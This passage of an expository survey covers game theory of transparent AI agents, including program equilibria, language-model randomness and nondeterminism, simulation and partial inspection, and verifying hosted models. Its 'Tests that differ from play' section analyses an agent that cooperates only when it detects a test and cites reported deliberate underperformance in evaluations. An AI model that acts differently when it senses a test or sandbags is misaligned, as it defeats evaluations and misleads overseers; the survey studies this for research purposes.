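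In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the players delegate a game to representatives and jointly instruct them to consider only some of the available actions and to value outcomes differently than the players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding safe improvements of this kind is NP-complete under certain assumptions, so no efficient general method is known. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) add in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that each player could verify that the other's representative follows its new instructions only by seeing a great deal of how that representative makes decisions.

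They propose token games, which need less transparency. The players first commit to what they will do after each possible pair of moves in the token game. They then write down their moves, reveal them at the same time and do what they committed to do. Anyone who watches can verify that they did so.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper gives an example based on Chicken, where each driver loses 9 in a crash. Bob has a third option, to concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0. He would never normally choose it, because swerving is better for him whatever Alice does. But it produces the largest total payoff, so both can gain if he concedes and Alice compensates him.

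| Moves | Original payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Token game payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| **Only Bob swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| **Only Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

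Each token payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change how the players rank gambles, so they have no reason to play differently. They may still both go straight, but each then gets −2 instead of −9. Raising only the crash payoff would have given them less reason to swerve.

The method assumes that players never choose an action when another would be better no matter what the other players do, and that they play two games the same way if the payoffs differ only by such a rescaling. The players must also be able to make binding joint commitments, though they need not agree on how likely each outcome is.

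Some games have no room for such an improvement. In the simpler Chicken game used earlier, every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 4. Raising one player's payoff in any of these outcomes would lower the other's, so payoffs of 1 and 3 must stay as they are. The only rescaling that keeps both fixed leaves every payoff unchanged, so the crash must still give each player 0.

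Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by involving an outsider. If both players' tokens are "straight", the players swerve instead and pay their combined 4 to the outsider, leaving each with 0, as in a crash. An outsider who expects this to happen a quarter of the time would pay up to 1 in advance, which the players can share. The price has to stay hidden from the players until afterwards so that the sale doesn't affect how they play.

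Many games have several safe improvements that favour different players. Agreeing on which one to adopt is then another bargaining problem for Alice and Bob.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem with programs that can renegotiate. Each contains a default program. If both programs can renegotiate, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce against each other. If both propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out, and otherwise they follow their defaults. Two firm programs that would have failed to arrange a meeting could agree on slot 3, which gives Alice and Bob 1 each.

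But Alice's program might propose slot 1 as the improvement while Bob's proposes slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players.

Under certain assumptions, neither player expects to lose by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee both of them a minimum payoff. This minimum is the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome (one with no Pareto improvement). In the meeting example, it is 1 for each player, which is what they would get by giving way completely. Alice's program should accept slot 3 only when it would otherwise do worse. If it accepted slot 3 from everyone, she might lose the chance to get slot 1 from an opponent that would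 have agreed to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that renegotiation can't always guarantee more than this minimum.

The guarantee doesn't require the players to predict each other's programs correctly. But they must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for accepting these extra outcomes. They must also accept more outcomes when they expect it to make no difference. Finally, the programs must be able to read each other exactly, and the players must know each other's payoffs.

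A guaranteed minimum may also encourage players to demand more. Without renegotiation, a firm program risks getting nothing. If Bob's program will accept slot 3 after a clash, a firm program earns Alice at least 1, so she has no reason to give way. If both players are firm for this reason, they meet in slot 3 for a total of 2, although either of the other slots would have given them 4. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage others to raise their demands, but how to define and test this condition is an open question.

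## Policies that act at random

The second premise of the argument from inspection to equilibrium is that a policy determines what its agent will do in this encounter. This is false for a policy that acts at random. If Alice's agent reads Bob's program for matching pennies and finds an instruction to show heads with probability ½, it knows the whole policy but still doesn't know which face will come up.

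The argument for equilibrium play can still hold when policies act at random, because an equilibrium requires players to know only each other's probabilities. Suppose Bob chooses by flipping a coin, and Alice must choose before she can see the result. Her expected payoff depends on the probability of each outcome. If she could foresee the result, she would win every time, even if the coin were fair. It therefore matters whether inspection reveals the probabilities, the outcome, or neither.

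### Deliberate mixing

A program can choose its actions at random by calling a random number generator, and anyone who reads the program can usually see the probabilities. Most software uses a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A reader who also has the seed can compute the numbers it will produce. A generator that measures physical noise has no seed, so its output can't be computed this way.

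Where the randomness happens also matters. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* gives the example of robots playing rock-paper-scissors. Bob can send one robot that picks its move at random, or he can pick at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each move has probability 1/3 either way, but someone who inspects the robot learns only the odds in the first case and the actual move in the second.

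### Sampling from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called a decoder then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. The token for looking up the order has a probability of 64% at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2.

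Anyone with the weights, the exact input and the settings can calculate these probabilities. The probability of a final action is much harder to calculate if the model reasons first, because different chains of reasoning can end in different actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. In practice, an inspector has to run the model many times and count how often it takes each action.

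The resulting probabilities may be far from those an equilibrium requires. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for matching on a particular option varies. In equilibrium, raising that prize doesn't change the player's own odds, which have to stay at ½ to keep the opponent indifferent. But when the prize was eight times the base amount, models that reasoned before choosing picked that option 95% to 99.7% of the time. Human subjects in an earlier experiment picked it 96% of the time. An opponent facing a 95% rate could earn 1.95 times the base amount, compared with 1.5 times in equilibrium.

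In many of their replies, the models calculated the equilibrium odds and then argued for one option anyway. In one reply, the model noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Models also have trouble following odds that someone else sets. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models asked to answer "1" with probability 49% answered "0" almost every time.

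A policy can also be predictable even if it chooses each option half the time overall. When the special prize was only twice the base amount, Gemma 4, playing as the player who wants to match, chose the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had varied the order, so Gemma 4 chose each option half the time, but anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted every reply. In a separate task with even odds, five of the six models switched options 80% to 99% of the time when they could see their previous choices.

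Giving the models a random number tool solved most of the problem when the prompt stated the odds, but in the game some models often didn't use it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions when the special prize was twice the base amount, but in only 7% when it was larger. Foster estimated that, against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied the model's past choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. The estimated gains against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

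Inspecting models like these often comes close to revealing which action they will take. The fourth premise, that each agent responds optimally, then fails because a player is predictable when it should not be.

### Unintended variation

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

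The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the decoder selects, which may then change the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where small early differences can grow into different chains of thought.

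Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects their order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports on a newer system, LLM-42, whose overhead falls mainly on the requests that need exact repeatability. It concludes that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem and that no fundamental limit prevents it.

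*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how much token probabilities changed when each prompt was run 50 times alongside varying other requests. About 90% of the probabilities hardly changed, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 were stable, while those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most. An agent that is nearly certain to cooperate will therefore be affected much less than one that relies on its token probabilities to mix evenly.

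Variation that neither player can predict becomes part of the policy's probabilities. Suppose Bob's chance of showing heads varies between 48% and 52% with server load and averages 50%. Alice can't profit from this variation unless she can tell when the server is busy.

| | Can the other agent learn the probabilities? | Can it learn the draw? |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate mixing** | Yes, by reading the program | Only with the seed, and not if the generator uses physical noise |
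| **Sampling from a language model** | It can calculate them for the next token, but usually has to estimate them for a final action | Often, if it has the weights, input, settings and seed |
| **Unintended variation** | Roughly, by repeating the query under similar conditions | Not without knowing the server's exact workload |

### Simulation that reveals only the odds

Kovařík and colleagues showed that simulation can make trust possible if it reveals the action the other agent will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* studies the case where simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In its main example, Alice decides whether to lend $100,000 to a business run by Bob's robot. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, and simulating the robot costs her 2.

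| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that partial trust isn't available, and that Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If simulation revealed the robot's action, Alice would foresee each defection and walk out, so Bob would gain nothing. But if simulation reveals only the probability, she will still trust the robot, because her expected payoff is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8.

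Bob can keep lowering the rate to 5/6, or about 83.3%, where trusting is worth nothing to Alice. He then expects 33.3 instead of 20. She would need a rate of 85% to recover the cost of simulating, but she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust, so it doesn't affect her decision. Simulating now loses her 2, so she won't do it. Bob's robot would defect if she trusted it blindly, so she walks out, and this is the only equilibrium.

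More generally, the paper proves that simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players than all the existing ones if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding and never picks a response when another would be better for both. The simulated player can respond harshly to every move except the one it wants, and leave the simulator with only what she could have guaranteed herself. She then has no reason to give up any payoff to simulate.

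### Games in which simulation still helps

Now suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. If it cooperates with probability *c*, she expects 120*c* − 100 from full trust and 35*c* − 25 from partial trust. These are equal when *c* is 15/17, or about 88.2%. Below that rate she would switch to partial trust, and Bob's expected payoff would drop from 29.4 to 11.8, so he has a reason not to lower the rate further. At 15/17, Alice expects 5.9 from trusting, which is more than the cost of simulating.

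In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She expects about $3,400 and he expects about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

This works only if partial trust offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Alice risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust and 100 to gain 20 with full trust. Lending half the money would mean risking 50 to gain 10. That option becomes worthless at the same rate of cooperation as full trust, so it wouldn't stop Bob from lowering the rate to 83.3%.

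Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob can opt out or each pick one of two projects. If they pick the same project, they face a trust problem there. Without simulation, both opt out, because Bob would be tempted to cheat in either project, and he loses heavily when Alice protects herself by walking away. With simulation, in one equilibrium, Bob's robot usually picks the project Alice prefers but occasionally picks the other. Bob still makes the robot only just reliable enough for Alice to trust it, but simulating it is worthwhile because she learns which project to pick.

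Hiding the outcome of a random draw can sometimes make cooperation possible. In the earlier password example, Bob turned Alice down because she could simulate his choice of password. If simulation reveals only the probabilities of his choices, he can generate the password at random and accept. The 2024 paper proves that in some games, revealing the probabilities adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, while revealing the action does not.

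Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation reveals only a robot's odds of taking each action. If Bob always sends the same robot, Alice learns nothing new by paying to simulate it. So even in the game with partial trust, she may walk out because she expects Bob to send a robot that defects.

Deciding whether this kind of simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the original ones is NP-hard. The same is true if the aim is to benefit only one player, raise the total payoff or help whoever is worse off. Bob has infinitely many robots to choose from because he can set the odds however he likes. The paper shows that it is enough to consider finitely many, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

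### Testing an agent by sampling

These results assume that simulation reveals the exact odds. An agent that can only run its opponent must estimate them from a limited number of samples, a case the paper leaves to future work.

Suppose that Alice's program in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs Bob's ten times, with fresh random numbers each time, and cooperates only if his cooperates in all ten runs. Bob's program doesn't run hers. If his program defects by mistake 1% of the time, it fails this test about 10% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. Bob then earns about 1.72 on average instead of 2, even if the mistakes are only rounding errors.

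If Alice's program accepts eight or more cooperations out of ten, accidental slips almost never matter, but Bob can now profit by defecting on purpose. A program that cooperates 95% of the time passes 98.85% of the tests, so it earns him 3 × 0.9885 − 0.95, or about 2.016. Her payoff falls to about 1.86. The table shows the rate of deliberate defection that earns Bob the most under each rule.

| Cooperations required | How often a program that slips 1% of the time fails | Bob's most profitable rate of defection | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff |
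|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 out of 10** | 9.6% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **9 out of 10** | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.002 | 1.99 |
| **8 out of 10** | 0.01% | 3.4% | 2.022 | 1.90 |

Requiring nine is a reasonable compromise here, since it forgives most accidents and costs Alice only about 0.01.

Taking more samples makes it easier to detect an unreliable program. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies tests that end at the first bad action, and notes that the chance of going undetected falls exponentially with the number of rounds. A program that defects 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten rounds and a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred. A program that passes every round may still defect in the real game.

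### Shared and disclosed seeds

An agent that knows another's random seed may be able to predict which action the other will take, as well as the probability of each action. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce the same text if they have the same weights, input, decoding software and seed, and if their calculations are exactly repeatable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that calculations are exactly repeatable for a local model that handles one request at a time, while the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0.

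Knowing the seed helps a great deal in predicting a model's tokens, even when the calculations aren't exactly repeatable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to check whether a company is running the model it advertises, by using the same seed and recalculating each token from the text before it. Over 98% of the tokens matched. Predicting a whole answer in advance is harder, because one mismatch can change everything that follows. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a 100-token chain of reasoning would match throughout only about 13% of the time, though a chain that didn't match might still lead to the same action.

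Whether Bob should disclose his seed before playing depends on the game. In matching pennies, disclosing it could let Alice win every time. In the lending example, disclosure could help them both, because Alice would know in advance if Bob was going to defect, and they could cooperate even without the option of partial trust. But it would also expose any password generated from the seed.

Sharing a seed by accident is a problem in games where the players' draws should be independent. If both programs in matching pennies use the same seed and turn it into heads or tails the same way, the coins always match. In other games, players benefit from shared randomness, for example when simulation-based programs need to punish a deviator at the same time.

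Bob can also disclose his seed after the game, so that Alice can check his agent's draw but can't exploit it. He has to fix the seed in advance, or he could search for one that produces the action he wants. He needs a new seed for the next game, because the old one would reveal every later draw in its sequence.

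## Policies that can be read only in part

If Bob sends a neural network instead of a short program, Alice's agent may be able to read every weight and still be unable to predict what the network will do. The argument from inspection to equilibrium then fails, because its first premise is that each agent can learn what the other's policy does by inspecting it.

### Having the weights without knowing the behaviour

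A network computes its output through many multiplications and additions, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "cooperate with cooperators". Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck" and note that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output, so a layer of ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. An agent that compared weights the way CliqueBot compares text would reject almost all of them.

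Ordinary programs can also be impossible to analyse. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will cooperate. Suppose Alice had a checker that always finished and always correctly predicted whether a program would cooperate with hers. Bob could submit a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of its prediction. The checker's prediction about this program would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

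Rice's theorem applies only to procedures that must give a correct answer for every program. FairBot gets around it by defecting whenever it finds no proof of cooperation, so it sometimes defects against a program that would have cooperated. With a neural network, the main obstacle is the number of possible inputs rather than Rice's theorem. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so Alice can find out how it responds to a particular input by running it, but she can't try every input. A prompt with 40 independent yes-or-no details has about a trillion versions, and Bob's agent might defect on any of them.

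### Predicting a model from its activations or explanations

Under the one-third rule, Alice needs to know how much the behaviour of Bob's agent would change if hers changed. Several recent studies test whether people or models can make this kind of prediction about a language model without running it on the changed input.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds surprising behaviour in language models and searches for edits to the prompt that remove it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, and it got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After an edit renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

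Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They gave it three interpretability tools, which describe a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) in words or as labelled features. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. One tool's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

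The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies of models trained to hide a quirk, where they could often flag a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that natural behaviour leaves no such anomaly, since its cause is in the prompt. If so, it may be easier to detect an agent trained to defect than to predict when an ordinary agent will defect.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, report more encouraging results from a tool trained directly to predict behaviour. It compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, which it uses to answer questions about the model. For example, it can detect secret hints in a prompt and attempts to get around a model's safety training. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that one of the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study makes verifiably false claims about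 a model's input text, and that further training doesn't make these claims rarer.

Alice's agent could also ask Bob's to explain itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a similar question. Reading the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for its answers.

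But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

It is also unclear whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues conclude that they do. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits, a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model trained on the same data did. Neither study's main tests gave the model a reason to mislead anyone, whereas an agent that intends to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 instead of 0 if its explanation persuades the other agent to cooperate.

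Imperfect predictions can still support cooperation. Suppose Bob's agent correctly predicts what Alice's agent will do with probability *c*, whichever action she chooses, and then copies the predicted action. By cooperating, Alice raises the probability that Bob's agent cooperates from 1 − *c* to *c*, an increase of 2*c* − 1. She should therefore cooperate if this increase is above 1/3, which means that *c* must be above 2/3. But if she can find a policy that defects and still looks cooperative to Bob's agent, she can get a payoff of 3 almost every time, however accurate his agent is about other policies.

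### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result for a model of partial transparency, in which a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and it depends on which one the opponent did submit. For example, an agent that knows only its opponent's model family might have a belief spread over all the programs in that family. The model reduces to the base game if every program produces the same belief, since players then learn nothing, and to the ordinary program game if the belief always identifies the opponent's program exactly.

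A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could get it to take any action they like by replacing it with another program that looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the base game. ("Pure" means that nobody randomises.) The proof is short:

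1. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's programs are in equilibrium, and that some other action would earn Alice more against the action Bob's program takes.
2. Alice could then switch to a program that takes the better action but looks the same to Bob's program.
3. Bob's program would receive the same belief as before and act as before, so Alice would gain. This contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium.
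4. Alice's action must therefore be a best response to Bob's. By the same argument, his is a best response to hers, so the two actions are an equilibrium of the base game.

The players can reach any pure equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that ignore what they learn about each other, as they can in the ordinary program game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is left, even if just one player has undetectable deviations. If Alice has them, steps 1 to 3 show that her program must defect. Bob's program must then defect too, because cooperating would give him −1, while always defecting guarantees him at least 0. In other games, cooperation can survive when only one side is readable. In the earlier savings example, the company's AI could not inspect Alice, but trusting an AI that cooperates was already her best response.

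### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem often doesn't apply when transparency is partial, because only some deviations are detectable. Duclaux and colleagues therefore computed the equilibria at many levels of transparency, using the same eight programs as in their study of full transparency.

They adapted each program to act on a belief about which opponent it faces. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least a number called its caution. Suppose FairBot's belief is 50% FairBot, 30% an unconditional cooperator and 20% an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8, and it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 or less. If it cooperates and the opponent is the defector, FairBot gets −1, so this version of FairBot can be exploited.

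The belief gives more probability to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measure resemblance in two ways. Behavioural signals depend on how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently. Syntactic signals depend on how many edits it takes to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

To compare the signals, they define the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, or the answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A transparency level of 0.48 therefore means the signal supplies about 1.4 bits. The table shows the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

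| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at level 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it under replicator dynamics. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, and populations below the thresholds almost always end in it.

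With a caution of 1, only full transparency is enough. Without full transparency, the belief assigns every program at least a small probability. Every program except the unconditional cooperator would defect against at least one possible opponent, so these programs cannot be certain enough to cooperate.

These thresholds depend on both the caution rule and the information available. Even at low transparency levels, the belief gives the highest probability to the opponent's actual program, so a program that considered only the most likely candidate could identify its opponent. The library has only eight programs, and none is designed to imitate FairBot and then defect, as a real opponent's program might be. The results also assume that FairBot fails to find certain proofs whose length is an open problem. If it does find them, cooperation at high levels of caution can appear at a low transparency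 level, disappear as transparency rises and then return. The experiment shows that partial information can support cooperation, but we can infer little about other agents from its particular numbers.

### Policies that respond to each other's parameters

An agent can respond to another agent's parameters without being able to interpret them. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies a simple case in which Alice chooses a number *a* and Bob chooses a number *b*. Alice's program cooperates with probability σ(*a* + γ*b*) and Bob's with probability σ(*b* + γ*a*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each program responds to the other player's number compared with its own.

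Suppose that both numbers start at 0, so that each program cooperates half the time. If Alice raises *a* by a small amount *d*, her probability of cooperating rises by about *d*/4, because the slope of σ at 0 is 1/4. Bob's rises by about γ*d*/4. Her own cooperation costs her 1 and his brings her 3, so her expected payoff changes by

(3γ − 1)*d*/4.

This is positive when γ is above 1/3. Below that, each player does better by reducing their number. The result is the one-third rule for small changes in policy.

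With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7 when both programs cooperate half the time, 1/4 when they almost always defect and 2/3 when they almost always cooperate. Todorov and colleagues simulated gradient ascent, in which both players repeatedly adjust their numbers to increase their own payoffs. When these numbers started close to 0, the players moved towards cooperation or defection much as the formula predicts.

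The threshold indicates which way the players move at first, not whether they end up in equilibrium. Suppose the coupling is 0.7 and both numbers have risen to 5, the maximum. Both programs then cooperate almost every time, and each player gets about 2. If Alice switches to −5, her probability of cooperating falls to 18%, but Bob's falls only to 82%, so her payoff rises to 2.27. Todorov and colleagues found that mutual cooperation also wasn't an equilibrium with the other payoffs at this coupling. When they raised the coupling to 1.5, it was.

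They also tested whether players could learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 learned to cooperate, but those whose programs initially responded to neither number did not reliably do so. One likely reason is that when Alice makes her program more responsive, only her own action changes at first. She benefits only if Bob later takes advantage of the change by cooperating more, and ordinary gradient ascent doesn't account for his later learning.

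### Tests that differ from play

As in the savings example, a test is useful only if the agent can't tell it from the real game or can't act on the difference. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found some models can deliberately underperform in tests when prompted to, but had not yet seen evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

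An agent can gain from cheating even if it recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose Alice's agent tests Bob's once, then cooperates in the real game only if Bob's agent cooperated in the test. Bob's agent looks for some sign of a test, such as an unusually tidy prompt, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the sign appears in a share *u* of tests and a share *v* of real games, then in the real game Alice's agent cooperates with probability *u* and Bob's with probability *v*. Bob's expected payoff is 3*u* − *v*, compared with 2 if his agent always cooperates.

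If *u* is 90% and *v* is 10%, cheating earns Bob 2.6. If *v* rises to 80%, his payoff from cheating falls to 1.9. Alice can therefore deter this kind of cheating by making her tests look more like real games or real games look more like tests.

### Verifying which policy runs

Even a thorough inspection is of little use if another policy then takes part in the game. If Bob shows Alice a cooperative agent but sends a defector in one game out of ten, he gets 2.1 on average and her payoff falls from 2 to 1.7. (A policy may also change between inspection and play because the agent is still learning.)

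Something similar already happens in the market for language models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 did not match the published weights. But a mismatch doesn't prove that a provider has switched models. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own temperatures and system prompts, usually without documenting them. A dishonest provider can make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only a few requests.

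If a model's weights are published, a customer can run a private copy and compare its answers with the service's. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such test, using about ten samples per prompt, had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations it caught. If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which may reveal that something has changed but not which model is running.

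Other methods need the provider's cooperation:

- **Hardware attestation.** A secure chip vouches for the software that is running. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that customers must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.
- **Signed records.** *AEX* (2026) proposes a way for model services to sign a record linking each request to its output, even when the request passes through intermediaries. But a provider that is willing to switch models could also sign a false statement about which one it used.
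- **Fingerprints of the computation.** A method called TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check it. *From Models to Services* reports that this can reveal a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The verifier needs the weights and the full prompt.
- **Cryptographic proofs.** A provider can prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. Such proofs have been very expensive: *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the cost at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the original computation.

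Song reduces the work that cryptographic proofs require by checking only a random sample of the computation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed record, that fixes the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. It then answers requests as usual and produces the proofs afterwards. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Verifying a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

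At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens in a response, and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and it does not protect against small changes to the output. An agent's choice to cooperate or defect may depend on one token, so such a proof would not guarantee that the committed policy made the choice.

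A stricter proof would support the third premise of the argument for equilibrium, that the policy an agent inspects is the policy that plays. It would not support the first premise, because it keeps the weights and prompts secret without revealing how the policy behaves. But if Alice has tested the policy Bob committed to, a proof that the same policy played would make her test results relevant to the real game.

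### Disclosing private information conditionally

Players may have good reasons not to let others read their whole policy. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code, as some conditional commitments require, may be impractical. An agent's instructions may also contain facts that an opponent could exploit, such as the highest price the agent's owner would pay.

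DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that reveal private information only if the other agent commits to using it in an acceptable way. Suppose Alice is selling an item that is worthless to her, and Bob values it at 10 or 4 with equal probability. Only Bob knows which. If Alice has to name a single price, her best choice is 10, which earns her 5 on average but means there is no sale if Bob values the item at 4. Simply revealing his valuation wouldn't help Bob, because Alice would charge him that amount.

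Bob's program could instead reveal his valuation only to a program that will charge him 8 if he values the item at 10 and 3 if he values it at 4. The item then always sells, Alice earns 5.5 on average, and Bob gains 2 or 1 instead of nothing. This works only if Alice's program can verify the valuation that Bob's program reveals. Otherwise, Bob would always claim to value the item at 4.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with such commitments, giving conditions under which players can reach outcomes that are efficient given everyone's private information, without a mediator. They also construct programs that carry out these commitments and form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can expect to gain more than a small amount by switching programs, given what that player knows.

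## Agents that know how similar they are

Alice's agent may know that Bob's agent has a similar policy, even if it cannot read that policy. For example, Alice and Bob may have bought the same language model, or models trained on much of the same data. An agent that knows this can use its own behaviour to predict the other's. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the similarity also gives the agent a reason to cooperate.

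### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

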